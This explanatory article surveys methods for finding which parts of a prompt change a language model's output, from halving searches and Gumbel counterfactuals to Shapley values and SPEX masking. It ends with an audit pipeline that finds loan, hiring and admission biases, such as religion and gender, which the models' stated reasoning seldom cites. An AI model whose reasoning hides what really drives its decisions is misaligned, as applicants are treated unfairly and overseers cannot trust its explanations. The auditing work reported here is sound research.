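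Features in real applications are rarely independent, so a detail that merely correlates with income can look relevant. Chandrasekaran and Klivans handle this by comparing applications that agree on the features directly linked to the one under test. In a simple case, the analyst would compare homeowners and renters with the same income. A relevant feature very probably shows an effect in at least one such comparison, and an irrelevant feature shows no effect in any of them.

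The method needs a map of which features are directly linked. Another algorithm can learn this map from data, but the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the number of links per feature. The guarantee also assumes that the same input always gets the same output and that the learner has a complete list of features. Neither assumption holds for a language model that samples its outputs and reads free text.

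### Choosing the inputs

An analyst who can submit new prompts can avoid most of this work. The analyst starts with two inputs that receive different decisions and lists the features on which they differ. The next step is to create a hybrid that takes half of those features from each input and keeps everything the inputs share. The hybrid's decision must differ from that of one of the two originals, so the analyst keeps the hybrid and that original and discards the other. The remaining pair has half as many differences but still receives different decisions, so the analyst can repeat the procedure until one difference remains.

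Suppose the model approves an application only if it contains both detail 3 and detail 6, and the analyst doesn't know this. One version with none of eight details fails, and another with all eight succeeds:

| Details included | Decision | Pair to keep | Remaining differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | reject | 1–4 and 1–8 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 1–6 | approve | 1–4 and 1–6 | 5, 6 |
| 1–5 | reject | 1–5 and 1–6 | 6 |

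After three queries, the analyst has two applications that differ only in detail 6 and receive different decisions, so detail 6 meets the definition of relevance. With 1,000 differences, the search takes about ten queries, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. To find detail 3, the analyst finds another pair of applications that receive different decisions, this time with detail 6 present in both, and repeats the search.

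The halving search works under both small rules. Under exclusive-or, it compares individual inputs, so opposite effects cannot cancel. Under "either one suffices", it starts from two applications, one with no supporting documents and one with several, and finds a document whose addition changes the decision.

The analyst must still start with two inputs that produce different decisions. Bshouty and Costa (2017), in *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries*, study the problem when inputs can be chosen freely. For a function with at most $d$ relevant features, they use a set of inputs in which every group of $d$ features takes every combination of values. If all the inputs in such a set produce the same decision, the function is constant. Without such a set, a learner could miss a rule that approves only one rare combination. Random inputs can form such a set. By their bound, 67 are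 enough for two relevant features among 1,000, with at least 99% probability. Bshouty and Costa credit Damaschke with showing that, once the learner has two inputs with different decisions, it can work out the whole function with further queries proportional in number to $d \log n$, where $n$ is the total number of features.

These figures assume noiseless decisions. If each decision matches the model's usual answer 95% of the time, the chance that all ten do is only 60%. Running each hybrid five times and taking the majority raises that chance to almost 99%, using 50 runs in total. But a majority vote would not detect a shift in the probability of "approve" from 0.58 to 0.53, because "approve" is the more likely answer in both cases. The analyst would have to estimate the probability at every step, which could take thousands of runs.

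For real prompts, the analyst also has to decide what to swap. If the two applications are versions of the same letter, the analyst might swap sentences, and the search could identify a decisive sentence that nobody had suspected. The analyst would still have to work out which property of that sentence mattered. If the letters have different structures, a hybrid may contradict itself or make no sense. Methods based on sparse Fourier expansions, which represent the output as a sum of a few interactions, instead use many masked versions of one prompt.

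### Holding the random draws fixed

Another way to deal with sampling noise is to use the same random draws for both versions of a prompt. A computer normally samples tokens using a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic procedure whose output looks random. An analyst who controls this step can reuse the same draws with a different prompt.

The Gumbel-max trick is a convenient way to do this. For each possible token $m$, the software adds an independent random number $U_m$ from a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to the token's logit $\phi_m$. It then outputs the token with the highest total:

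$$Y = \arg\max_m\,(\phi_m + U_m)$$

This gives each token the same probability it has under ordinary sampling. All the randomness is now in the $U_m$, so if they stay fixed, any change in the output comes from a change in the logits.

Fixing the draws makes a large difference in the loan example. With two possible answers, one set of draws amounts to a single number between 0 and 1, and the model approves if that number is below its approval probability. If the added sentence lowers this probability from 0.58 to 0.53, only draws between the two values change the decision, so it flips in 5% of paired runs, always from approval to rejection, compared with 49.5% when the draws are independent. Detecting the sentence's effect four times out of five would take about 160 pairs instead of about 1,500. For a one-word answer, though, an analyst with access to the logits could calculate both probabilities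 without sampling. Fixed draws are more useful for longer outputs, where there are too many possible texts to list.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to texts whose original random draws are unknown. For each position, the algorithm draws a total score for the token that appeared, then draws lower scores for all the others. Subtracting the logits from these scores leaves random numbers that could have produced the text. Rerunning a changed model with those numbers shows what it might have written instead.

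They used this to look for side effects of editing a model. One edit made GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, place the Louvre in Rome. The researchers had the original model continue the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences for up to 25 tokens, then ran the edited model on the same prompts with the recovered draws. The continuations typically differed by 10–15% in edit distance, a measure of how many changes turn one text into the other, although few of the sentences could have been related to the Louvre. This effect would have been hard to see with fresh draws, because the continuations would have differed even without an edit.

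Of the new versions of 75 texts that placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6% placed it in Rome. Other details also changed, including, in one case, the founder and date, from Bernard le Gendre in 1308 to Pope Hadrian in 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the edit had side effects, or that the model associates certain places with certain facts. They also note that small differences in token choice accumulate quickly as a text grows. After the first different word, the same random draws apply to a different context, so later differences are only indirect effects of the edit.

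Their experiments changed the model, but the same approach works for prompts. At about the same time, Chatzi and colleagues used it to change details such as the name of a story's protagonist.

### Comparing whole distributions

Beckers argues that none of this machinery is necessary to find out what a model might have written in response to a different prompt. The analyst can just submit the other prompt. He treats the language model as a nondeterministic causal model, in which the prompt determines a probability distribution and the choice of token is a basic chance event with no hidden cause. If the model gave output $y$ to prompt $x$, the distribution of outputs it might have given to a different prompt $x^*$ is

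$$P^*(Y^* = y^* \mid Y = y,\, X = x,\, X^* = x^*) = P(Y = y^* \mid X = x^*).$$

The original output $y$ does not affect the right-hand side, because every new token depends on the entire text before it, including the prompt. Once the prompt changes, the original output gives no information about the chance events that would have followed. The analyst can estimate the distribution by running the model repeatedly, even if it is a commercial model that gives access only to its outputs.

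The disagreement is clearest for an individual applicant. Suppose the model approves an application 40% of the time with a certain sentence and 50% of the time without it, and it approved an applicant who included the sentence. Beckers shows that deterministic accounts of the hidden draws can disagree about whether the application would have failed without the sentence. In one account it would have failed, because every draw that leads to approval with the sentence leads to rejection without it. A separate 50% of draws lead to approval without the sentence. In another account it would still have been approved, because every draw that leads to approval with the sentence also does so without it, as do a further 10% of draws. Both accounts reproduce the 40% and 50% exactly, so running the model more times could not distinguish them.

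Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other sampling mechanisms would produce the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. They reject one alternative, which lays all tokens along a line and picks the one at a random point, because its answers depend on the arbitrary order of the vocabulary. They favour the Gumbel method partly because it has counterfactual stability. Roughly, this means that a new prompt can change the output from A to B only if it increases B's probability by a larger factor than A's. Their other argument comes from Thurstone's model of human choice, in which people add independent random noise to the value of each option and choose the highest. If sampling works this way and there are more than two options, the noise has to follow a Gumbel distribution. They describe this argument as an appeal to precedent, and it isn't evidence of how a particular company's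 software samples tokens.

Beckers replies that stability is a preference about which counterfactuals to consider, and that an analyst can impose it directly without assuming a hidden mechanism. He also gives an example where there are three possible outputs and stability rules nothing out. After the prompt changes, two of the outputs have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, but the Gumbel method assigns them 0.35 and 0.65. He sees nothing that could be learned from the original output to justify the difference.

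Beckers objects to settling the matter by modelling the actual random number generator, because the answer would then depend on irrelevant details. If the generator starts from the time of day, the most likely answer to a different prompt could depend on whether the question was about Tuesday or Wednesday. He adds that Judea Pearl designed deterministic causal models for cases where "randomness surfaces owing merely to our ignorance of the underlying boundary conditions". That description fits an unrecorded feature in a loan application well, but it fits the sampling step less well because programmers intend that step to behave like chance.

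Beckers's approach is the better starting point for finding relevant features, because relevance is a difference between the output distributions for two prompts. Holding the random draws fixed leaves those distributions unchanged, so over many runs both methods measure the same average effect. However, the share of flipped decisions in the loan example is 5% or 49.5%, depending only on how the analyst pairs the runs. Fixed draws are useful for comparing long outputs with fewer runs, and Beckers accepts that stability has practical uses. They are a poor choice for finding small edits that produce very different outputs, because they favour outputs close to the original.

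Estimating a whole distribution is practical only when there are few possible answers, as in yes-or-no decisions and multiple-choice questions. Beckers concedes that repeated sampling is not feasible when there are very many possible outputs. An analyst studying a model's written loan assessments would therefore have to sort them into a few categories, such as whether they recommend approval, and could miss a feature that changes only the wording.

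## Finding the parts of a prompt that matter by masking them

Masking is a way to search a single prompt for the parts that affect the output. The analyst hides some parts, runs the model again and compares the outputs. The halving search needed two applications with different decisions, but masking needs only one prompt because the masked versions provide the comparison.

Suppose the prompt has $n$ parts, which may be words, sentences or whole documents. For any set $S$ of parts, let $f(S)$ be a single number that measures the model's output when it receives only those parts, with a placeholder such as an underscore in each gap. If the output is a decision, $f(S)$ can be the probability or the logit of one answer. For written answers, *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) measures how likely the model still is to produce the answer it gave to the full prompt.

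### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

In this example, a loan application has three attachments: a payslip, an employer's letter and a bank statement. The table gives invented probabilities that each of two models approves the application.

| Attachments shown | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| payslip | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| letter | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| statement | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| payslip, letter | 0.6 | 0.6 |
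| payslip, statement | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| letter, statement | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| all three | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Leave-one-out hides one part at a time and records how far the output falls. This needs only $n + 1$ calls to the model. In Model 2, each attachment scores 0.2. In Model 1, the statement scores 0.2, but the payslip and the letter both score zero because either one is enough, as in the earlier example.

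Shapley values avoid this by adding the parts one at a time, in every possible order. The value of part $i$ is the average change in output when it arrives:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi} \big[f(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - f(P_i^{\pi})\big],$$

where $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of parts that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. In Model 1, the payslip arrives before the letter in three of the six orders and raises the probability by 0.4. In the other three it adds nothing, so its value is 0.2. The letter also gets 0.2, and so does the statement. The three values add up to 0.6, the full rise from 0.2 to 0.8.

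Model 2 has the same Shapley values, although hiding the payslip alone lowers its output and leaves Model 1's unchanged. One number per part can't show that two parts overlap, or that they work only together. Kang and colleagues give the example of a film review containing "never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately give positive credit to "never" and to "fails", although the phrase is positive because of the pair.

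Exact Shapley values also require the model's output for all $2^n$ subsets of $n$ parts, which takes eight calls for three parts, about a million for 20, and about $10^{30}$ for 100. Common software therefore estimates the values from a sample of masks. Interactions between parts are even harder to compute. According to Kang and colleagues, earlier methods scored them by listing every combination up to some size, and could handle only about 20 parts.

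### Writing the output as a sum of interactions

SPEX avoids listing the combinations by writing $f$ as a sum with one term for every set $T$ of parts, called a Fourier expansion:

$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T).$$

The coefficient $F(T)$ measures the importance of the combination $T$. Its sign in the sum is positive if the prompt shows an even number of the parts in $T$, and negative if it shows an odd number. For Model 1, let $p$, $l$ and $b$ stand for the payslip, letter and bank statement, each equal to $-1$ when shown and $+1$ when hidden. Then

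$$f = 0.6 - 0.1p - 0.1l - 0.1b - 0.1pl.$$

The last term is the overlap between the payslip and the letter. Model 2 has no such term: its expansion is $0.5 - 0.1p - 0.1l - 0.1b$. Kang and colleagues also derive the Shapley values from the coefficients:

$$\phi_i = -2 \sum_{T \ni i,\ |T| \text{ odd}} \frac{F(T)}{|T|}.$$

This formula skips every set with an even number of parts, including all pairs, which is why the two models look the same.

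The expansion alone saves no work, because it has as many coefficients as there are subsets. SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large and that each of these involves only a few parts. If so, a well-chosen set of far fewer masks can identify them.

### How SPEX chooses its masks

The software first draws eight random patterns, each covering about half of the parts. It combines these patterns in every possible way, which gives $2^8 = 256$ masks. These are too few to separate all the coefficients. If two words always appear and disappear together, for example, comparing outputs can't show which one matters. The 256 outputs therefore determine only 256 sums, each containing the coefficients of many sets. Since few coefficients are large, many of these sums should contain only one large coefficient.

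To find which set that coefficient belongs to, the software repeats the 256 masks but flips a fixed selection of parts, showing those that were hidden and hiding those that were visible. A coefficient changes sign if the selection includes an odd number of the parts in its set.

With seven parts, three such selections can identify any single part. The first selection is parts 4, 5, 6 and 7, the second is parts 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the third is parts 1, 3, 5 and 7. If the large coefficient belongs to part 5, its sign changes when the first or third selection is flipped, but not the second. Writing 1 for a change and 0 for no change gives 101, which is 5 in binary. A coefficient that belongs to the pair of parts 1 and 4 gives the same result, so identifying larger sets takes more selections.

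SPEX takes these selections from BCH codes, a family of error-correcting codes developed for digital communication. It needs roughly $t \log n$ selections to identify sets of up to $t$ parts. Smaller coefficients in the same sum can make some of the signs wrong, but the basic decoder can still recover the set if the set's size plus the number of wrong signs is at most $t$. Kang and colleagues used $t = 5$, so the decoder can recover a three-part interaction despite two wrong signs.

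The software does all this with three independent groups of patterns. When it identifies a coefficient in one group, it subtracts that coefficient from the sums in all three, which may leave another large coefficient on its own. It repeats this until it finds no more. The number of model calls is about $3 \times 2^8 \times t \log n$, so it grows slowly with the length of the prompt. A prompt with 37 to 92 parts takes 27,648 calls, and one with 974 to 1,992 parts takes 43,008.

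### How well the expansion predicts the model

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews, on questions about a paragraph that require counting or arithmetic, and on questions whose answers draw on several Wikipedia articles. A small classifier judged the reviews, and a Llama model with three billion parameters answered the questions. For each prompt, they generated 10,000 new random masks and compared the predicted outputs $\hat f$ with the real ones:

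$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (\hat f - f)^2}{\sum (f - \bar f)^2}.$$

A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the average output $\bar f$ scores 0. LIME, one of the baselines, fits a weighted sum with one weight per part, and SHAP estimates Shapley values.

| Task and prompt length | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 16–31 words | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Film reviews, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
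| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| Paragraph questions, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| Paragraph questions, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 |
| Wikipedia questions, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

SHAP scores poorly partly because Shapley values are only meant to add up to the right total. LIME is a fairer comparison, and SPEX beat it in every row. On short reviews, methods that list every combination did as well as SPEX, so SPEX's advantage is that it also works on long prompts. On those prompts, it beat LIME by 0.09 to 0.14, but it left nearly half of the variation unexplained on the longest paragraph questions.

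The test masks behind these scores hide each part with probability one half, so for a prompt of 1,000 words, almost all of them hide between 450 and 550 words. An expansion that predicts the outputs for these masked prompts well could still mispredict the effect of a small change to the complete prompt. Kang and colleagues partly addressed this by hiding only the few parts that each method rated most influential. On long prompts, hiding the parts chosen by SPEX changed the output more than hiding those chosen by methods that ignore interactions. In one prompt of 128 sentences, the largest three-sentence interaction SPEX found was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

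They then applied SPEX to a puzzle that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. The puzzle resembles the trolley problem, except that the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. SHAP attributed the error mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found an interaction between "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley".

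*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a check that replaced words with ordinary alternatives instead of leaving gaps. Replacing only "trolley" with words such as "tram" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to almost zero. This is good evidence that the familiar wording caused the error, although replacing four other words would have been a useful control.

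### Reducing the number of calls

Making tens of thousands of calls to explain one output is impractical for many large models. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this number by further assuming that large interactions contain smaller interactions that are also large. They examined 20 samples from a film-review task and an image-captioning task. When they removed one part from a set with a large coefficient, the remaining set also had one of the largest coefficients more than 80% of the time on average.

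ProxySPEX uses ordinary random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees to the model's outputs. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether word 12 is visible, that ends in a number. The prediction is the sum of the numbers from hundreds or thousands of trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Trees can represent interactions because the effect of one answer may depend on the answers before it.

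The software then calculates the Fourier coefficients from the trees, without calling the language model again. Where a tree splits on part $i$, the average of its two branches gives the coefficients of sets without $i$, and half the difference gives those of sets with $i$. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the accuracy of the full set of trees.

ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the calls on the film reviews and captions. It was only about three times faster on the reviews and five times faster on the captions, because fitting the trees also takes time. Across four datasets, Butler and colleagues used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ masks, or roughly 1,300 to 5,300 for a prompt of 100 sentences. ProxySPEX predicted the outputs about 15–25% better than LASSO, a regression that gives each part a single weight and sets many weights to zero. ProxySPEX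 kept improving with more masks, while LASSO levelled off.

The method works less well when a combination of features has a strong effect but no smaller combination within it does. The simplest case is the exclusive-or of tone and length, where only the pair has an effect. The fitting procedure adds one question to a tree at a time, and a question about tone or length alone doesn't improve the tree's predictions. Butler and colleagues confirmed the weakness in simulations with ten random five-part interactions and no smaller ones. SPEX doesn't depend on smaller combinations having effects, so its extra calls may be worthwhile when an analyst suspects that only the full combination matters.

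### Explaining how often an output has some property

When a model writes stories or reports, an analyst may care less about the exact wording than about a property of the text, such as whether it is toxic. This property can vary between runs of the same prompt, so *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) defines an explanation over repeated generations. A separate classifier scores each output, and the analyst chooses how to combine the scores, for example as an average or as the share of toxic outputs.

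Let $g(E)$ be the combined score when the set of passages $E$ is masked, and let $\tau$ be a threshold. If the full prompt scores above $\tau$, then $E$ is an explanation when

$$g(E) < \tau \quad\text{and}\quad g(E') \ge \tau \ \text{ for every proper subset } E' \text{ of } E.$$

The explanation is minimal in the sense that every passage in it is necessary, but a different explanation for the same prompt may be shorter.

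GPT-2 usually wrote stories with negative sentiment when asked for a "horrible" short story about a dog. Without that word, the average sentiment over 100 runs rose above zero, so "horrible" is an explanation if the threshold is an average of zero. Some of the new stories were still very negative. An analyst who wanted very negative stories to be rare would need a different condition, which might give another explanation or none.

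The search algorithm first masks each passage separately, which is leave-one-out with repeated runs. It then tries combinations of the passages that were not sufficient alone, starting with the smallest combinations. This can find passages that have the same effect. For example, a Llama model's continuations of a long argument about the right to own dogs had a negative-sentiment score of 0.96. One sentence in the argument called any infringement on dog ownership immoral, and another condemned coercion against a person's dog. Masking both brought the score down to about zero, but masking either one alone was not enough.

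With few runs, however, irrelevant words can pass the test. To explain why models wrote news stories that a classifier labelled right-leaning, Goethals and colleagues ran each version of the prompt ten times and set the threshold at five right-leaning stories. Suppose a headline produces such stories 60% of the time and none of its words matters. Masking any one word would then give fewer than five right-leaning stories 17% of the time. In a ten-word headline, the chance that at least one irrelevant word passes is 84%. Their toxicity experiment used 100 runs per version, which gives much more precise estimates.

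They also tested whether the words they found had an effect in other prompts. They took headlines not used in the search and chose the 100 with the most occurrences of the top 20 words. The model OLMo wrote right-leaning stories for 49.8% of these, compared with 38.3% for 100 random headlines. The difference could be due to topic, since the words included names such as "Netanyahu". Replacing the words with synonyms is a better test because it keeps the topic, and it lowered the rate from 49.8% to 31.4%.

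Even so, paraphrasing random sentences produced most of the improvement in their sentiment experiment. The original story prompts had an average negative-sentiment score of 0.39. Paraphrasing randomly chosen sentences lowered it to 0.31, and paraphrasing the sentences in the explanations lowered it to 0.28. Knowing the explanation therefore added only a small benefit, though the random choice included a sentence from the explanation 31.6% of the time, which would have narrowed the gap.

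### What the analyst still chooses

All of these methods test the parts of a prompt without requiring the analyst to guess beforehand which ones matter. The analyst still has to decide how to split the text, which output to score and what to put in place of the masked parts.

How a prompt is divided into parts limits what the search can find. Masking whole sentences won't reveal which word in a sentence matters. Goethals and colleagues masked words in headlines and sentences in long story prompts. For finer detail, they suggest searching for the sentences that matter first, then searching for words only within those sentences.

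The score determines what counts as a change in the output. When SPEX scores a written answer by the probability of the original wording, a part may appear important because it affects the phrasing, even if the conclusion stays the same. Goethals and colleagues avoid this by using classifiers, but the analyst must then know which property to look for. If a model always leans the same way politically, whatever the prompt, their algorithm will find no explanation. They point out that this result is informative because it suggests the cause lies in the model.

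### Are masked prompts too unnatural?

Researchers disagree more about what to put in the gaps, because a text with gaps is unlike anything the model normally processes. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) gives the example of a hypothetical classifier that treats every ungrammatical sentence as negative. It correctly rates "It's a masterpiece" as positive, but masking almost any word makes the sentence ungrammatical and flips the rating, so almost every word appears to matter. When words are masked in a negative sentence, the rating stays negative, so no word appears to matter.

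Something similar may have affected Goethals and colleagues' results. Given a headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate, OLMo wrote right-leaning stories in eight of ten runs. Masking "Trump" reduced this to zero, but masking the word "to" reduced it to one. Such a large drop is unlikely to be chance, and "to" has no obvious political content, so the gap itself may have changed what kind of text the model wrote.

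Harbecke and Alt propose filling each gap with words that a language model considers likely in that position. The relevance of word $i$ is then the original output minus the average output over these replacements:

$$r_i = f(x) - \sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{\setminus i})\, f(x_{\setminus i}, w),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without word $i$ and $w$ is a replacement. They tried this on a review that called a film "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". Replacements for "forced" included "warm" and "beautiful", which changed the classifier's verdict from negative to positive. "Forced" therefore received a high score, which it did not get from deletion or from a placeholder. Across three tasks, the correlation between the new scores and those from deletion ranged from 0.25 to 0.60. The choice of filler clearly matters, but these correlations don't show which scores are more accurate.

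*ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) extended this approach to models that generate text. The method repeatedly replaces a random 30% of the tokens with predictions from another language model, RoBERTa, and gives more weight to the tokens whose replacement makes the original next word less likely. In tests on six models with up to about seven billion parameters, it took 108 to 364 steps on average to meet the stopping condition with RoBERTa's predictions, compared with 3,126 to 4,878 with random words.

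The resulting scores were not consistently more accurate. Random replacement words did better for all six models on one of the two measures, which is how much the output changes when the important tokens are damaged. But both measures damage tokens by setting some of the numbers that represent them to zero, which also creates unnatural input, so they can't show whether natural replacements give a truer explanation.

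Plausible replacements can also hide a part that matters by putting the same word back. If an application mentions "Mary" several times, a language model asked to fill in a missing pronoun will usually choose "she" again. The output then stays the same and the pronoun scores near zero, even if the loan model relies on it. A placeholder removes the pronoun, and replacing it with "he" would test its effect directly. Replacing several parts at once makes good replacements harder to generate, as Harbecke and Alt acknowledge, because the language model has less context from which to predict each word. A sensible compromise is to search with placeholders and then retest the parts that appear to matter by substituting ordinary words, as in the trolley example.

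### From a passage to a concept

Masking identifies a passage in one prompt, but an auditor usually wants to know about a property that many prompts share. Suppose hiding the sentence "I volunteer at my temple every weekend" makes the model more likely to approve an application. The model may be responding to the religion, to the volunteering or to any personal detail, and the masking result would be the same in each case. To separate these explanations, the auditor has to write new versions of the sentence and try them in other applications, as concept-level tests do.

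Masking can also miss a concept such as formal tone, because hiding one sentence of an application doesn't change its tone, and hiding every sentence removes the whole application.

Combining results from many prompts helps only when the same wording recurs. Goethals and colleagues could count the most frequent words in their explanations of political leaning, but they could not do the same for sentences in the story experiment, because the stories shared no sentences except the instruction. The word counts still needed interpretation. "Netanyahu" was more prominent in the explanations for Llama, and "IDF", the abbreviation for Israel's military, in those for OLMo. The researchers recognised that both words concern the same topic, which the algorithm could not do.

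## Letting a language model propose features and testing each one

Testing a concept such as formal tone requires someone to think of it and write versions of a text with and without it. A language model can do both, so an auditor can test dozens of concepts without naming any of them. However, the search covers only the concepts the language model suggests.

Researchers first combined proposing and checking this way to compare collections of texts. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 five texts from each of two collections and had it complete a sentence about how the collections differed. Ten texts are too few to represent two collections, so a second model checked each of the 60 descriptions on 400 random pairs of texts. On 54 datasets that people had already described, one of the system's five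 best descriptions was close to a human one 76% of the time. A smaller GPT-3 without the checking step or extra training reached 7%.

A bank that gave such a system its approved and rejected applications would probably learn only that the approved applicants earn more. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, let the user state a goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs. They tested this on 300 artificial pairs of text collections, each with one relevant difference and a more conspicuous irrelevant one. The system was correct 12% more often with the goal than without. They warn that it finds correlations rather than causes.

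### From 30 applications to a list of concepts

Arcuschin and colleagues run experiments on edited cases instead of comparing past ones. Their pipeline starts from a set of inputs, such as the 2,500 loan applications. Software converts each application into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups similar applications into ten clusters and picks three from each. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reads these 30 applications, without any decisions, and lists concepts that might influence the decision. For each concept, o3 also writes one instruction for adding the concept to a text and one for removing it.

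The researchers told o3 to imagine a malicious or biased person making the decision, and to look for details that should not matter, such as protected attributes. They also asked for broad categories with two opposite values instead of exact details. o3 produced 256 concepts for the loan task, and removing near-duplicates left 191. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1 mini, then wrote two versions of each application, one with the concept and one without. Screening these edits for side effects left 152 concepts.

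The model under test makes a decision on each version. Arcuschin and colleagues were looking for influences that a model's reasoning does not disclose, so they dropped a concept if more than 30% of responses cited it as a reason for the decision. They checked this first on the unedited applications and again on the pairs whose decisions differed. They used GPT-5 mini to identify the citations. It agreed with human annotators on 84% of 100 examples, and in most of its errors it reported a citation that the humans did not see.

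Few concepts survive all of this. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the loan task, the numbers were:

| Outcome | Concepts |
|---|---|
| Dropped because the reasoning cited them on unedited applications | 68 |
| Dropped because the reasoning cited them when the decision flipped | 59 |
| No significant effect | 22 |
| Reported | 3 |
| Total | 152 |

Religion was one of the three. The model's reasoning cited it in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

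### McNemar's test

McNemar's test decides whether the flips are more than sampling noise. It uses only the pairs whose decisions differ. Let $b$ be the number of applications that the model approves only with the concept, and $c$ the number that it approves only without it. If the concept has no effect, sampling still flips some decisions, but each flip is equally likely to go either way. The difference $b - c$ then varies around zero with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{b+c}$, so the test statistic is

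$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}.$$

In an example with invented counts, the model approves only the minority-religion version in 224 of 2,500 pairs and only the majority-religion version in 131. The difference of 93 is 3.7% of all pairs, and $z = 93/\sqrt{355} \approx 4.9$. If religion had no effect, a $z$ this far from zero would occur less than once in a million studies.

Arcuschin and colleagues ran each version only once, at a temperature of 0.7, so some of the flips in both directions are probably noise. This noise makes a real effect harder to detect because it increases $b + c$, but it doesn't bias the result in either direction.

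### Correcting for many concepts

The loan run on Claude Sonnet 4 tested 84 concepts for an effect. If none had an effect, testing each at the usual 5% level would still produce about four false findings. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/84, or about 0.0006. This keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%. For religion, the probability of a result this extreme by chance (the $p$-value) was about 0.0000009, far below the stricter threshold.

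The correction also makes small effects harder to detect. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of 1,600 pairs receive different decisions, a test at the 0.05 level has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 3.1 percentage points. At the 0.001 level, the effect would have to be 4.6 points for the same chance. In a separate run with 281 concepts on Google's Gemma 2 9B, presenting the applicant as female raised loan approval by 2.2 points, with a $p$-value of 0.003. An auditor who had tested only gender would have reported this effect, but the pipeline did not, because testing 281 concepts lowered the threshold to about 0.0002.

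To save money, the pipeline starts with about 200 applications and adds more in stages. Checking the results at every stage creates more chances of a false finding, so the early thresholds are much stricter. With 84 concepts and 2,500 applications, the formula requires $z$ to exceed about 12 after 200 applications, 6 after 800 and 3.4 after all 2,500. The pipeline also abandons a concept when simulations put its chance of reaching significance below 1%. These two rules cut the total cost by roughly a third. The main experiments cost about $5,000 in model fees, or $97 per reported effect.

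### What the search found

Besides making the loan decisions, the seven models decided which of 1,336 job applicants to interview and which of 1,500 students to admit. Across these 21 combinations of model and task, Arcuschin and colleagues reported 52 effects, averaging 3.4 points and ranging from 1.5 to 6.0.

Most of the effects concerned gender, race or ethnicity, which earlier hand-made audits had covered. Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination, but they have no direct evidence for this. The hiring task used only one job, in software engineering, so it can't show whether the direction of these effects depends on the occupation.

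Besides English proficiency and formal writing in the loan task, the search found one other new feature, Spanish fluency. Adding Spanish to a résumé raised the interview rate of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, by 4.0 points, although the job did not require it. To test whether the model was rewarding languages in general, the researchers compared Spanish with French, German and Mandarin in four other models, using 200 résumés each. Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while the effects of French and German ranged from −2.5 to 2.0 points. Mandarin had a large effect in one model. The researchers interpreted this pattern as a sign that the models respond partly to ethnic or cultural background. The evidence is weak, because none of these results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests and QwQ-32B was not among the four models.

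In one example of the formality effect, Gemma 3 27B rejected a casually worded application for a holiday loan and approved a formal version with the same financial figures. But the formal version also mentions that the holiday is for the applicant's family, while the casual one describes only the applicant's own enjoyment. This is one pair among many, and the screening step rated most of the edits for this concept as good, but some of the 4.4-point effect could still come from differences like this.

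Chua and Evans used inserted hints and found that reasoning models were more open about what influences them. But on the loan task, the search found that QwQ-32B and a Qwen model with the same base but no reasoning training each had three effects that their reasoning did not disclose, though the concepts differed. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that results from hints may not carry over to features that occur naturally.

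### How reliable the reported effects are

Only 35 of the 52 effects (67%) have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, which is odd for effects that passed a much stricter test. Arcuschin and colleagues cite the 67% as evidence that the effects are not merely noise, but do not explain the other 17. The likely cause is their use of the Agresti–Caffo method, which assumes two separate groups of applicants, although each application here appears in both groups. Ignoring this pairing makes the intervals too wide. With the invented counts above, an interval that uses the pairing runs from 2.2 to 5.2 points, while the published interval for the religion effect runs from 0.4 to 7.0. McNemar's test accounts for the pairing, so it is the better guide to whether an effect exists.

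The sizes of the effects are less certain. Arcuschin and colleagues describe them as lower bounds, because their filters remove borderline cases. A lower bound makes sense for the number of effects, but strict thresholds tend to exaggerate the sizes of the effects that pass. If the true effect is 3 points and only estimates above 4 points are significant, every significant estimate will be too high.

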